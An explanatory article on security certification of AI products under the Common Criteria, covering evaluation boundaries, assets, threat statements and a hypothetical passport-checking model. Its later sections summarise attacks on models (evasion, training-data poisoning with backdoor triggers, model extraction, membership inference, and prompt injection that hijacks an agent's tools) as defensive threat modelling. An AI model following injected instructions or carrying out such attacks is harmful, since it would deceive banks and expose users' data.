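# Third-party security certification of AI products

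## What does a security certificate for an AI product claim, and who issues it?

In third-party security certification, a body independent of both maker and buyer states in writing that a product meets specified security requirements. The practice developed around ordinary information technology. An agency that buys a firewall or a smart card seldom has the skill or access to examine how it works inside, so it relies on someone else to do so. The main international method is the Common Criteria, the standard ISO/IEC 15408 for specifying and evaluating the security of IT products. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces it to 1994, when six governments in North America and Europe merged their separate criteria. By March 2021, 31 government organisations had joined the arrangement for recognising one another's certificates. Makers of AI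 products have begun to use the method too. MindSpore, Huawei's software toolkit for building and running machine-learning models, has received Common Criteria certificates.

Most AI products are conventional software with a trained model inside. The model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, from a few thousand in a small classifier to hundreds of billions in a large language model. During training, a program runs the model on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model on new inputs, with its weights fixed, to produce outputs. Suppose an airport buys a program that marks X-ray images of bags that contain a weapon. Engineers wrote the code that checks operators' passwords and displays the results, but training produced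 the rule that distinguishes a gun from a hairdryer, and that rule exists only as weights.

### Who does what, and who pays

The developer makes the product. The sponsor requests and pays for the evaluation. The sponsor is usually the developer, but can be a large customer. The evaluation laboratory examines and tests the product. The certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In many countries it is a government agency, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The accreditation body inspects the laboratories and certification bodies but does not examine the product.

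Accreditation bodies assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for the competence of testing laboratories. They assess certification bodies against ISO/IEC 17065, which requires that the staff who decide on a certificate are not the ones who did the evaluation. Some government certification bodies operate under a statute instead. Neither standard is specific to machine learning. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) has no competence requirements for evaluators and refers readers to ISO/IEC 19896-3, which covers basic method but not technology-specific skill. Accredited laboratories may therefore differ widely in how much they know about attacking trained models, and a buyer has to ask.

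The sponsor pays the laboratory. A Common Criteria evaluation usually costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months to years, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former laboratory evaluator's catalogue of how these evaluations go wrong. Certification bodies may also charge the sponsor a fee, and accreditation bodies charge the organisations they inspect. The process is for the buyer's benefit, but the buyer pays none of these parties directly and has no say in the choice of laboratory.

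Critics have long objected to that arrangement. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019), which draws on interviews with 18 experts on the Common Criteria and on an aviation software standard, relays the complaint that vendors can shop for a laboratory that charges less, works faster or examines products less closely. This is an argument about incentives, and the paper does not measure how often it happens. The main safeguard is the certification body's review, but the reviewers work mostly from the laboratory's own records, so they can spot a test with poor evidence more easily than a test that nobody thought to run.

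### Declarations, audits and uncertified evaluations

Sales material tends to blur the distinction between product certification and several related kinds of claim. One is self-declaration, in which a developer states that its own product meets a set of requirements. The statement may be true and may carry legal liability, but no outsider has checked it.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, an outside auditor examines a company's policies, how it assigns responsibility, and its procedure for assessing the risks of the AI systems it builds or uses. The certificate names an organisation and a range of activities, so a company could hold a valid one and still sell a baggage scanner that no outsider has tried to fool.

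Evaluators can also test a product thoroughly without issuing a certificate. Research groups and government institutes that attack a language model before its release often work this way, and share or publish their findings. Their tests can be harder than any in a certification scheme, but they have no fixed set of requirements to pass and no second body that has reviewed the testers' work. The Common Criteria also separates evaluation from certification. The standard covers the process up to the evaluator's pass or fail, and leaves certification to whoever runs the national scheme.

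### The Common Criteria chain

The definitions here follow the 2022 edition. ISO, the international standards organisation, published a new edition of the part that contains the assurance levels in April 2026 (ISO, 2026) and of the general model in May 2026 (ISO, 2026). The changes listed in the June 2024 draft of the general model (ISO, 2024) are tidier terminology, better alignment between documents and corrected errors, none of which alters the steps below.

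The developer first defines the target of evaluation, which is the exact version and parts of the product that the laboratory will examine. It can be only part of the product. For the baggage scanner, it might include the login screen, the image store and the file of weights, but not the X-ray machine. Everything outside the target of evaluation belongs to the operational environment. The developer then writes the security target, a document that sets out what the laboratory examines, against which threats, and what security the developer claims. If a group of buyers or specialists has already published a protection profile, which is a reusable set of security requirements for a class of products, the developer can base the security target on it.

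The security target starts by describing the security problem, including assets, threats and assumptions. An asset is something of value that the product must protect, such as the weights, the training data or the correctness of the outputs. A threat is an adverse action by a described attacker against a named asset, such as a dishonest operator copying the weights and selling them to a rival. An assumption is a condition that the evaluation takes as true without testing it, for example that the scanner is in a locked room or that its administrators are honest. Assumptions may concern only the product's surroundings, never its own behaviour, and evaluators can object to unrealistic ones.

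Common Criteria calls the security problem "axiomatic", meaning that how the developer derives this list of threats falls outside the standard. A developer who leaves out an awkward threat can therefore still pass. Common Criteria also warns that the usefulness of the result depends strongly on the quality of the list. This matters more than usual for AI products, because the attacks characteristic of them are recent and still multiplying.

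The security objectives come next. They describe the intended solution in plain language and divide it between the product and its environment. An objective for the target of evaluation might be "The software keeps the weights confidential." The laboratory assumes, without checking, that an objective for the environment is met, such as "The airport admits only authorised staff to the scanner room." The developer must show that at least one objective counters each threat and that every objective has a reason to be included.

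The developer now translates the objectives for the product into functional requirements, which state what the product must do for security. The wording comes from a standard catalogue with blanks to fill in, so that readers can compare one security target with another. Sun and colleagues list the catalogue's eleven classes:

- security audit
- communication
- cryptographic support
- protection of user data
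- identification and authentication
- security management
- privacy
- protection of the security functions themselves
- use of resources
- access to the product
- trusted paths and channels

This is the vocabulary of operating systems and network equipment, and it suits the scanner's login screen very well. No class covers whether a learned model gives the right answer, although the standard lets authors write their own "extended" requirements, in the same form, where the catalogue has nothing suitable.

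There are also assurance requirements, which state what evidence and examination are needed to believe the security claims. They cover, for example, design documents, source code, test records, user guidance and version control.

The laboratory first checks that the security target is complete and consistent, then evaluates the product. Evaluators install the product by following the developer's instructions, test its functions, independently check some of the developer's test results, and search for weaknesses that an attacker could use. They rate these weaknesses by attack potential, a score for how much time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. The product can pass with a "residual vulnerability", which is a flaw that only an attacker stronger than the stated one could exploit.

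A product passes if it has met all the assurance requirements in its security target, and otherwise fails. The laboratory explains its verdict in the evaluation technical report, a full record of its tests that normally stays confidential. If the certification body accepts this report, it issues the certificate and publishes a certification report summarizing what the laboratory evaluated and the result.

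### What EAL1 to EAL7 grade

Many certificates carry an evaluation assurance level (EAL), a standard package of assurance requirements. Part 5 of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), defines seven levels, each requiring more than the one below it.

| Level | Official name | Main additions to the examination | Attacker that the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Short security target, interfaces and user guidance; independent tests; search for publicly known flaws | None named in the summary |
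| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Full security target, basic design, the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage; controls on the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Modular design; source code or its equivalent | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions; well-structured internals | Moderate |
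| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of selected security policies; simple, layered design | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal high-level design; independent confirmation of all developer tests | High |

The levels grade the depth of the examination, not the strength of the product's security, because the developer chooses separately what the product has to do. A scanner with an EAL4 certificate for its login screen has been examined more deeply than one with an EAL2 certificate that covers detecting disguised weapons, but an airport might reasonably prefer the EAL2 scanner.

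The last column of the table complicates this a little, because from EAL4 upwards evaluators also test against stronger attackers. Sun and colleagues say that the number does not measure security, but also that, of two products with the same security features, the one with the higher level is more secure. That second claim seems too strong. The higher level gives a buyer better grounds for confidence, but the other product may be just as secure and only have been evaluated less thoroughly.

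AI products look unlikely to reach the upper levels. According to Common Criteria, EAL4 is the highest level at which a developer is likely to find it economical to adapt an existing product line, and EAL7 is practical only for narrow security functions suited to extensive formal analysis. An access-control module might qualify, but a model with billions of weights is very far from that description. The United States scheme has dropped the levels, as Patel notes, and evaluates each product against the exact contents of a protection profile.

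### The narrow claim

The chain supports one claim, that an accredited laboratory examined this version of the product, in this configuration, against this security target, by this published method, and that a certification body reviewed the work. Patel words the claim almost the same way and calls every word of it "load-bearing".

The issuer does not claim that the product is free of vulnerabilities, and makes no claim about parts outside the boundary, other settings, or the next version. If the developer drew the boundary to exclude the product's most popular features, the product can be certified without anyone having examined them. This is easy to miss because public lists of certified products often give the name of the whole product. Common Criteria includes an explicit caution against reading such an entry as an evaluation of the whole. The buyer also has to check that the threats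 in the security target are the ones the buyer faces, that the real environment matches the assumed one, and that staff have installed and run the product according to the developer's guidance. If any of these conditions fails, the buyer can no longer rely on the assurance.

Suppose the security target for the airport's scanner software names the weights as the only asset and a dishonest operator as the only attacker. The certificate then supports a claim that the software resists that operator's attempts to steal the weights, but the evaluation has not tested whether the scanner finds guns.

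### Why a learned model is hard to certify

The developer could write a functional requirement about the model's answers, but no complete specification of the correct answers exists. Conventional requirements can often be written as a list. Patel describes a security target with twelve cipher suites (named combinations of encryption algorithms), where the evaluator tries the connections one at a time and finds that the product supports only nine, which shows exactly where it falls short of the claim. No such list exists for the scanner. A greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels, with 256 shades, can take more than 10^96,000 forms, and the developer has labels for perhaps a few million of them. The training examples are a sample of the wanted behaviour, and the right answer for every other image depends on the judgement of a human who has not yet looked at it.

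In Common Criteria, a vulnerability is a weakness that somebody can use to violate the functional requirements. If no requirement covers the model's answers, a wrong answer violates nothing, however dangerous it may be, and this undermines the basis of the method. Patel concludes that it is still unclear what a functional requirement for a classifier should state, or what a prescribed test of it would involve. His laboratory experience, from 2019 to 2021, was with network and server products, so he is reasoning from the structure of the standard rather than reporting a failed attempt. His argument also leaves room for partial specifications, which define some property of the outputs without specifying every answer.

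The other difficulty is that trained models make mistakes at some rate even when nobody attacks them. A network device fails its test if it accepts a single forged credential, but a scanner that is right 99 per cent of the time is expected to be wrong about 100 times in 10,000 bags. A requirement for such a product therefore has to specify a maximum error rate, and the laboratory has to estimate the product's actual rate from a sample. Samples give weak evidence about rare failures. If 3,000 randomly chosen test images produce no errors, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true error rate is below about 0.1 per cent, and only for images drawn in the same way.

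Common Criteria allows for such errors, since a threat under the standard can come from an accident as well as from a malicious person. But a smuggler may also attempt an evasion attack, which means changing an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. A low error rate on ordinary luggage does not show how often someone could succeed by rearranging a bag until the alarm stays silent. A testable claim about the scanner would need at least two error rates, one for ordinary bags and one for bags prepared by an attacker of stated ability, with a description of the bags each rate covers.

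## Which parts of an AI product fall inside the certificate?

A certificate can cover a model's error rate only if the model is inside the target of evaluation, and the developer decides what that target includes. Part 1 of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), allows the target to be a whole product, part of one, several products together, or a technology that may never become a product. The security target must describe the physical and logical extent of the target of evaluation as the customer receives it.

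A hypothetical document checker, which a company sells to banks, makes the options easier to compare. When someone applies for an account on their phone, the bank's app photographs their passport, and a trained model scores the photograph from 0 (forged) to 1 (genuine). The bank accepts high scores, rejects low ones and has its staff review the rest. The main attacker is an applicant with a forged passport.

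### Six places to draw the line

The company could cite a certificate for its development framework, the software library that its engineers used to build and train the model. To get that certificate, the framework's maker gives the laboratory the library's code, descriptions of its interfaces, test scripts and user guidance. Engineers who use the framework can conclude that the evaluated functions work as described. The bank learns nothing about the checker, because people can build a bad model with a good framework. MindSpore's certificate has this kind of boundary. *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024) puts both training a model and running one in an application out of scope.

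If the target is the trained model file, the developer hands over the exact weights, the code that runs them, an account of the training and a set of labelled test images. Under an audit catalogue in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), for example, the developer shows that no data leaked between the training, validation and test sets, that nobody used the test set during development, and that the model worked in a field trial on new data. The design evidence required at higher assurance levels is harder to supply, because nobody designed the individual weights. The bank could conclude that this file reached a measured error rate on the laboratory's images, but that rate may not hold if the bank's app crops photographs differently.

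A developer can also put the model's input and output filters inside the boundary. The checker might reject blurred photographs before they reach the model, and return only "accept", "refer" or "reject" instead of the score. The laboratory then needs the filters' code and a way to test the model with and without them, because filters can change the verdict. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) discusses an attacker who studies a model's predictions to infer whether a particular record was in its training data. According to the paper, this attack fails if the application returns only the predicted label, even though nobody built a defence against it. The same weights could therefore fail a privacy test on their own but pass it as part of an application. The bank could rely on that pass only while the raw scores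 stayed switched off.

With a hosted service, the bank sends photographs to the company's servers and never holds the model's weights. The company has to give the laboratory access to a running deployment and evidence about its administrators and release process. Patel points out that the customer has no configuration of its own to reproduce, because the vendor runs the only deployment and keeps changing it. Some of the infrastructure also belongs to a cloud provider. A virtual machine's encryption keys depend on random numbers that reach it through layers the company cannot inspect.

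Applus+ Laboratories' *Common Criteria Certification for Cloud Services* describes a pilot evaluation of Microsoft Intune, a cloud service for managing mobile devices. The National Information Assurance Partnership, which runs the United States scheme, led the pilot. Some of the laboratory's questions led to formal rulings, and other difficulties required alternative tests or evidence. From a similar evaluation of an AI service, a bank could conclude that the service met its requirements when it was tested, but would struggle to confirm that the same model is in use today.

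The company might instead sell a kiosk with a camera, a lamp and the model built in. It would then give the laboratory sample devices, firmware and hardware designs. Because the laboratory controls the lighting and the camera, it can test real forged passports instead of image files, and the bank gets a claim much closer to its problem. But a certificate for the device need not cover the model. Common Criteria gives the example of a family of biometric devices whose main protection profile leaves out the matching function, which decides whether the person is who they claim to be. Add-on modules cover matching, with their own assurance requirements. A laboratory could similarly examine a kiosk's login code in more depth than its model, provided somebody had written the profiles. A developer working without a profile could leave the model out of the evaluation.

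An agent is a model that can operate other software as well as answer questions. Suppose the checker can also search the bank's records, email the applicant for a better photograph and open the account. The laboratory now needs a list of these tools and their permissions, the code that executes the model's requests, and test copies of the connected systems. It could use conventional methods to test whether that code ever opens an account without staff approval, whatever the model outputs. It is much harder to test whether the agent uses its permitted tools sensibly, for instance when a forged passport has instructions to the model printed on it. A bank could therefore have good evidence for the approval rule and none about how sensibly the agent uses its tools. Any tool that the bank connects later is outside the certificate's boundary.

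### What assumptions move out of scope

Common Criteria gives reasons for not examining a product's environment. Its evaluation method does not suit some controls, checking everything may cost too much, and another evaluation may already have covered a component. These reasons are sensible, but each assumption about the environment makes someone else responsible for ensuring it holds, and that person may not know it.

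The assumption that the checker runs on a secure host, where only authorised administrators can read the disk, is reasonable in a bank's locked data centre. But if the company later ships the model inside a phone app, the attacker owns the host and can copy the weights.

An assumption about input checks can remove even more from the evaluation. If the security target states that the bank's app submits only photographs its camera has just taken, the evaluation excludes an attacker who sends an image file straight to the server. That attacker can adjust individual pixels, which is far easier than printing a passport with the same effect. The bank's app developers then have to block such files. Under Common Criteria, buyers are expected to deal with assumptions by other means, such as installing a separately evaluated firewall or writing penalties into staff contracts.

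Someone might plant images in the training data that teach the checker to accept any passport with a small mark in one corner. The model would still pass tests with ordinary passports, which lack the mark. It is doubtful that a security target may assume the training data is clean, since assumptions cover only the product's surroundings and the developer trains the model before delivery. On a strict reading, the training data belongs with the development evidence, since evaluators may already examine the security of the developer's premises. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a survey centred on aviation, describes a similar proposal to treat training data exactly like aircraft design data. According to the survey, the proposal does not explain how to validate the model against performance requirements. A developer can also avoid the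 subject by leaving data tampering off the list of threats.

### Three ways to get the boundary wrong

Patel describes three scoping failures. One is a boundary that is too broad, where the vendor has promised design evidence and test access for components it does not control, such as a bundled library. Suppose the document checker's sales team wants the whole product certified, including a face-matching model licensed from another firm. The laboratory asks for that model's training records, the supplier refuses, and the evaluation stalls.

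A certification boundary that is too narrow leaves out what customers rely on. For example, a passport checker's certificate might cover only its login screen, audit log and encrypted image store. The product could then pass every test without anyone testing whether it detects forged passports. AI developers are especially likely to draw the boundary too narrowly because the standard's catalogue doesn't cover a model's answers.

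The third failure is delegating security functions to systems or people outside the boundary. In Patel's example, a security target states that a company's central directory handles authentication, so the evaluation assumes that function instead of testing it. He accepts that each delegation may be reasonable but warns that enough of them leave little to evaluate. The checker's model could be inside the boundary while the security target assumes that the bank's app guarantees live photographs, the host protects the weights and the bank's staff catch the difficult forgeries. The laboratory would then test the model only on the easy cases.

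Patel blames organisations more than technology. Sales teams want to certify as much as possible, while consultants look for the smallest claim that an evaluator can check. He finds signs of this in public documents, including a security target for Red Hat's JBoss server software whose revision history shows the boundary being both widened and narrowed. He makes no claim about how common the problem is.

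His remedy is to name who will provide the design evidence and test access for each component inside the boundary, and to get outside suppliers' commitments in writing before signing the contract. This works well against boundaries that are too broad. With an AI product, it also encourages developers to draw the boundary too narrowly, because the model often has the weakest evidence and leaving it out is the easiest way to satisfy the rule. The developer also needs to ask what the buyer would lose if each excluded component failed.

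### Parts that another company made

Many AI products contain a foundation model, a large model that one company trains on broad data for others to adapt. Common Criteria distinguishes three ways of combining components. In a layered product, one component uses another beneath it without changing it, as a smart card's software uses its chip. In a networked product, two components exchange messages. An embedded component, such as a library, works inside a larger product with little or no separation, so it can bypass or alter the product's other security functions.

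Common Criteria has techniques for reusing an earlier evaluation in layered products. One of them specifies what the chip maker and its laboratory must pass on, including a technical report for the laboratory that evaluates the layered product. The standard has no explicit constructs for networked or embedded products, which are the arrangements AI developers mostly use.

A foundation model reached through an interface is a networked component. The product's developer sends it requests but has neither its weights nor its training records, and usually cannot stop the provider from changing it. Unless the provider takes part in the evaluation, the realistic choice is to treat the model as part of the environment and assume that it works as intended. If a document checker consists mainly of requests to such a model, its certificate will then leave out most of what the bank wanted to know.

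Open weights, which anyone can download, are easier to evaluate. The developer can freeze the file and give it to the laboratory, which can attack it as often as it likes, but the original training data is usually unavailable. A certificate for the base model might help one day, but the layered technique requires the base component to stay unmodified. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own examples, changes the weights and breaks that condition. The product also cannot rely on functions that the base model's evaluation left out. If that evaluation covered only protection of the weights against theft, it would provide no assurance that the document checker's answers are correct.

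Conventional libraries raise a similar problem when their makers keep the source code secret. At EAL3 the developer must show that it keeps the product's source code under configuration management, recording and controlling every version. Read literally, this requirement would exclude any product with a closed third-party component. CSEC, the Swedish certification body, ruled in *Scheme Note 30 CM of third party components* (2020) that the requirement does not extend to the source code of every such component. A certification body could make a comparable ruling about a foundation model's training data. Evaluations could then go ahead, but buyers would have less evidence than they would expect from the assurance level.

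### Certifying data, training and model separately

Anisetti and colleagues would instead divide the product into the training data, the training process and the model in operation. Each part would have its own property, target and method of collecting evidence, the three things that a traditional scheme specifies.

One worked example is a program that detects malware from performance measurements of the computer it protects. The property to be certified is robustness against attackers who alter those measurements to hide malware.

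| Dimension | Requirement | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No planted samples in the training set | A detection technique found none | Pass |
| Process | Training uses two named strengthening techniques | The code and saved checkpoints showed neither | Fail |
| Model | Detects more than 95 per cent of disguised malware samples | Detected none | Fail |

This has an advantage over testing the model alone because it also covers the data and training and gives the buyer a possible reason for the failure. The paper attributes the failure to the missing techniques, which is plausible, but it does not report retraining the detector with those techniques and testing it again.

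The proposal only partly solves the boundary problem. An attacker who falsifies the performance measurements could defeat the detector even if its data, training and model were all sound. Anisetti and colleagues recognise that certification should consider the integrity of those measurements, but leave products built from several connected components to future work. Also, a developer who rents a foundation model through an interface cannot submit the model's data or training process, so a certifier can only test the model.

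The paper also allows a separate certificate for each dimension. The malware detector could then earn a certificate for the robustness of its training data while missing every disguised sample, and a salesperson could show buyers that misleading certificate. The paper's alternative is a single certificate that combines the dimensions under predefined rules, but it does not specify them. One obvious rule would be to require the model itself to pass.

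### A boundary for the document checker

Suppose the invented company fine-tunes an open-weights model on its own passport images and sells the checker as software that runs on the bank's server. A reasonable boundary might look like this.

| Area | Inside: the laboratory examines it | Outside: the laboratory does not examine it | Assumed without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Filter that rejects blurred images | The bank's app and the applicant's phone | The app sends only live photographs |
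| Model | Fine-tuned weights, the code that runs them, the company's own training images | Training data of the original open-weights model | Nothing; the security target does not list tampering with that data as a threat |
| Text-recognition library | The shipped version, tested through the checker | The supplier's development records | Nothing |
| Decisions | Score limits for accepting, referring and rejecting | Staff who review referred passports | Staff are trained and honest |
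| Server | Login, audit log, encryption of stored images | Operating system and hardware | Only authorised administrators have access |

If the product passed, the bank could conclude that this version detects forged passports at the tested rate when photographs arrive through an app that works as intended. The bank would have no assurance about image files sent directly to the server, or about a hidden weakness that the checker inherited from the original model.

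The bank might reasonably ask the company to bring the live-photograph check inside the boundary. But the bank wrote the app, so the company has no design documents for it and could end up with a boundary that is too broad. The company could instead supply its own camera module for the app and have the laboratory examine it. This would raise the cost of the evaluation, and the bank would have to keep using the evaluated version of the module.

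## What is being protected, and from whom?

After drawing the boundary, the developer of the document checker has to list the assets inside it. Common Criteria describes the usual damage to an asset as a loss of confidentiality (the wrong people obtain it), integrity (somebody or something corrupts it) or availability (it is missing when authorised users need it). The table applies these properties to the agent version of the checker.

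| Asset | Property at stake | Example of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Confidentiality, integrity | An outsider learns whose passports the company trained on, or slips in forgeries labelled as genuine |
| Weights | Confidentiality, integrity | A rival copies the file, or an insider replaces it |
| Architecture (the model's internal layout) | Confidentiality | A forger builds a similar model to practise on |
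| System instructions (the developer's standing orders to the model) | Confidentiality, integrity | An applicant extracts the rules for referring a passport, or overrides them |
| Retrieval data (documents the product looks up while working) | Confidentiality, integrity | Somebody edits the list of valid passport designs |
| Correct outputs | Integrity | The checker accepts a forgery |
| The service itself | Availability | Nobody can open an account for a day |
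| The agent's authority | Integrity, confidentiality | The agent opens an account without approval, or emails out a customer's records |

Not every product has all of these assets. If the company started from an open-weights model, the architecture is already public and only the fine-tuning is secret. Conventional assets, such as passwords, access keys and source code, also need protection, and a thief with an administrator's password could reach most of the assets in the table.

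The weights matter most to the company, the training images to the people in them, and correct outputs to the bank. Since the company writes the security target, it can easily list the weights and forget to include correct outputs.

### How to write a threat

A threat statement needs an attacker, an action and an asset, and under Common Criteria the author can describe the attacker by expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. It helps to add the consequence, meaning which property the asset loses and what that costs its owner. A well-formed threat to the checker might read:

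An applicant with a forged passport, image-editing skills and a good printer can submit five photographs a day through the bank's app, which shows only the verdict. The applicant alters the printed page until the checker wrongly accepts it, and the bank opens an account in a false name.

The laboratory knows from this that it should test printed passports and withhold the model's scores from its testers, and it knows how many attempts to allow. A reader can also see which attackers are left out, such as a criminal gang with hundreds of app accounts.

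The threat statement "Hackers may use adversarial AI techniques to compromise the model" is too vague to be useful. It could refer to stealing the model's weights or fooling the model, by anyone from a teenager to an intelligence service. An evaluator could therefore try one weak attack and report that the product had countered the threat.

A threat statement can follow the standard's form and still be vague. One example in Common Criteria is a worm that seriously degrades a wide-area network, with no description of who released it or what they could do. For AI products, *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) suggests useful distinctions between recreational attackers with few resources, committed activists, organised crime, and state-sponsored groups with almost unlimited resources. The passport gang probably deserves its own threat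 statement, because it can lose many accounts and keep going while it learns what works.

### What each kind of attack damages

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the most useful public catalogue of attacks on machine learning. It treats predictive systems, which output a label or number, separately from generative ones, which produce text or images. It classifies attacks by the stage of the product's life and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to break availability, integrity or privacy, where "privacy" also covers the secrecy of the model itself and so roughly means confidentiality. For generative systems it adds a fourth goal, enabling misuse.

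**Evasion** makes outputs incorrect, often through changes to the input that are too slight for people to notice. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that made vision models mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs and made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. A passport forger may not need to make the changes subtle, because no staff look at the passports that the checker accepts. Breier and colleagues also count physical tricks as evasion, such as holding a photograph in front of a camera.

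**Poisoning** corrupts the model before anyone uses it. An attacker can insert or alter training examples, or tamper with the weights and offer the model for others to build on. They may want to ruin the model for everybody, cause errors on a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor activated by a secret trigger, like the small mark on the passport. Many large training sets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace the content. Backdoors can survive further training, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, so the company can't assume that fine-tuning on its own passport images has removed any backdoor from the open-weights model it started from.

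**Model extraction** compromises the confidentiality of a model's weights and architecture. The attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to work out the model's internals or train a substitute. Vassilev and colleagues report that an exact copy is impossible to obtain this way, but a substitute that performs similarly may be enough. In one case, researchers used only queries to recover the width of the hidden layers and the weights of one layer from commercial language models. Extraction is often a first step, since a forger with a good substitute can practise on it without alerting the bank.

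**Inference about training data** damages the confidentiality of that data. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training set. A simple version works because training reduces the model's error on the examples it used. If the model's error on somebody's passport image is below a threshold, such as the average error on training images, the attacker concludes that the image was probably in the training set. Other attacks reconstruct records or estimate what share of the training set had some sensitive attribute.

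The main defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about any one record. It protects against membership inference and reconstruction but gives no guarantee against model extraction. Several attempts to use it to stop attackers from estimating group attributes have also failed. A developer who lists "privacy attacks" as one threat could therefore claim to have countered all of them with a defence that works against only some.

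**Prompt injection** works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. In a direct attack, the user types instructions that override the developer's. In an indirect attack, a third party hides them in a web page, document or email that the product later reads, and the user is often the victim. The damage depends on what the product can reach. For some models, a few fixed queries extracted more than 60 per cent of the system instructions in certain test sets. An email assistant could forward private messages to an attacker, or send the same malicious instructions to everyone in the user's address book.

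For an agent, the asset at risk is its authority to act. Vassilev and colleagues find that current defences don't fully protect against prompt injection, and recommend that designers plan for it to succeed. The threat statement should therefore name a consequence that ordinary code can block, such as "opens an account without staff approval". If the consequence were "follows malicious instructions", prevention would depend on the model itself.

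**Denial of service** damages availability. An attacker who can only send queries can still choose inputs that make a model use as much time and energy as possible. Hidden instructions can also tell an assistant to finish a long task before it answers, or not to use its search tool. In the last case, the service still runs but without search, a loss that a simple measure of uptime would miss.

An attack class identifies only the action in a threat, so the developer still has to specify the attacker, asset and consequence. The NIST taxonomy, for example, lists prompt injection under all four goals and data poisoning under several.

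The taxonomy also leaves out attacks that resemble traditional hacking, including attacks on the platform that runs the model. For example, it omits a dishonest airport operator copying the scanner's weights from a disk, although this may be the easiest way to steal them. A developer who used the taxonomy as a complete checklist would guard against theft through queries but overlook this kind of direct copying.

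### How ATLAS and OWASP differ

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs a public knowledge base of attacks on AI called ATLAS. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) describes how ATLAS is organised by the stages of an attack. The attacker first reads the target's research papers and blog posts, then acquires tools such as libraries of ready-made attacks, before approaching the model. This sequence helps a developer write the "opportunity" part of a threat. For example, if the company's engineers have blogged about which open-weights model they used, the security target shouldn't describe an attacker who doesn't know which model it is.

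ATLAS draws on recorded cases, so gaps are likely. Tidjon and Khomh took 15 attack scenarios from it and added others from the AI Incident Database and published research, partly to find threats that ATLAS had not yet documented. Both ATLAS and the attacks have changed since 2022, but a record of past attacks will always lag behind new ones.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes ranked lists of risks for application developers. Its 2025 list for products built on large language models includes "excessive agency", which roughly means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. Excessive agency is a design weakness. To describe a threat, the developer must also say who would exploit that weakness and what they would gain. OWASP's lists are probably more useful for finding design mistakes than for deciding which attackers to consider.

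### What the attacker knows and can reach

Attacks on the same asset can differ enormously in difficulty. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and defences, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between.

They treat capabilities separately. An attacker may control some training examples, their labels, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, or may only be able to query the model. For generative systems, they add control over resources, such as a web page that the product will read. An attacker who knows the weights can't necessarily change them. Someone who downloads a copy of the checker can study its weights, but can't alter the copy on the bank's server.

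The threat of a forged passport changes with each position.

| What the attacker has | How the attacker gets the forgery accepted |
|---|---|
| Queries that return only a verdict | Prints many variants, submits them, and keeps any that the checker accepts |
| Queries that also return a score | Makes one change at a time and keeps those that raise the score |
| The name of the open-weights model that the company adapted | Designs a forgery that fools the public model and hopes that the checker makes the same mistake |
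| The checker's exact weights and code | Calculates how each part of the image affects the score, and may need only one submission |
| Influence over the training data | Plants forgeries with a small mark, labelled as genuine, and later prints the mark on a real forgery |

An attacker who can influence the training data may still face limits. If the company's own staff label every image, an outsider can supply pictures but can't choose their labels. Vassilev and colleagues list poisoning under this restriction as a separate attack, called "clean-label" poisoning. If a security target specifies only that "the attacker may influence the training data", it is unclear whether the product resists attackers who can choose labels or only those who can't.

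Black-box attacks are considered the most practical because they need only the normal interface. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and researchers use them mainly to test a system against the worst case. If a certificate considers only black-box attackers, however, the correctness of the outputs depends on the weights staying secret, so the security target must also cover anyone who might steal or extract them. Even secrecy may not be enough, because some attack phrases that researchers developed on open-weights language models also worked on closed ones.

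A developer could reasonably state two threats, one from an applicant who can only submit photographs and one from a forger who has obtained the weights. The product may resist the first but not the second, and the bank would learn more from that than from a single claim about "attackers". The laboratory also needs these details about each attacker to score the effort an attack takes.

### What the draft European standard names

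European standards bodies are preparing their own list. The draft standard prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), contains cybersecurity specifications for AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk. It was still a draft when they circulated it for comment in May 2026. It groups the threats under six headings:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning
- adversarial attacks or model evasion
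- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws
- threats related to generative AI models

The asset list is in Annex D, a binding annex that the standards bodies sell as part of the full draft. The freely available text names several assets indirectly. The European Commission's request for the standard, reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, gives training data sets and trained models as examples of "AI specific assets". In the draft's definitions, a confidentiality attack may target information about training data, model parameters or proprietary behaviour, including system prompts. Other definitions cover fine-tuning data and the data a model receives in use.

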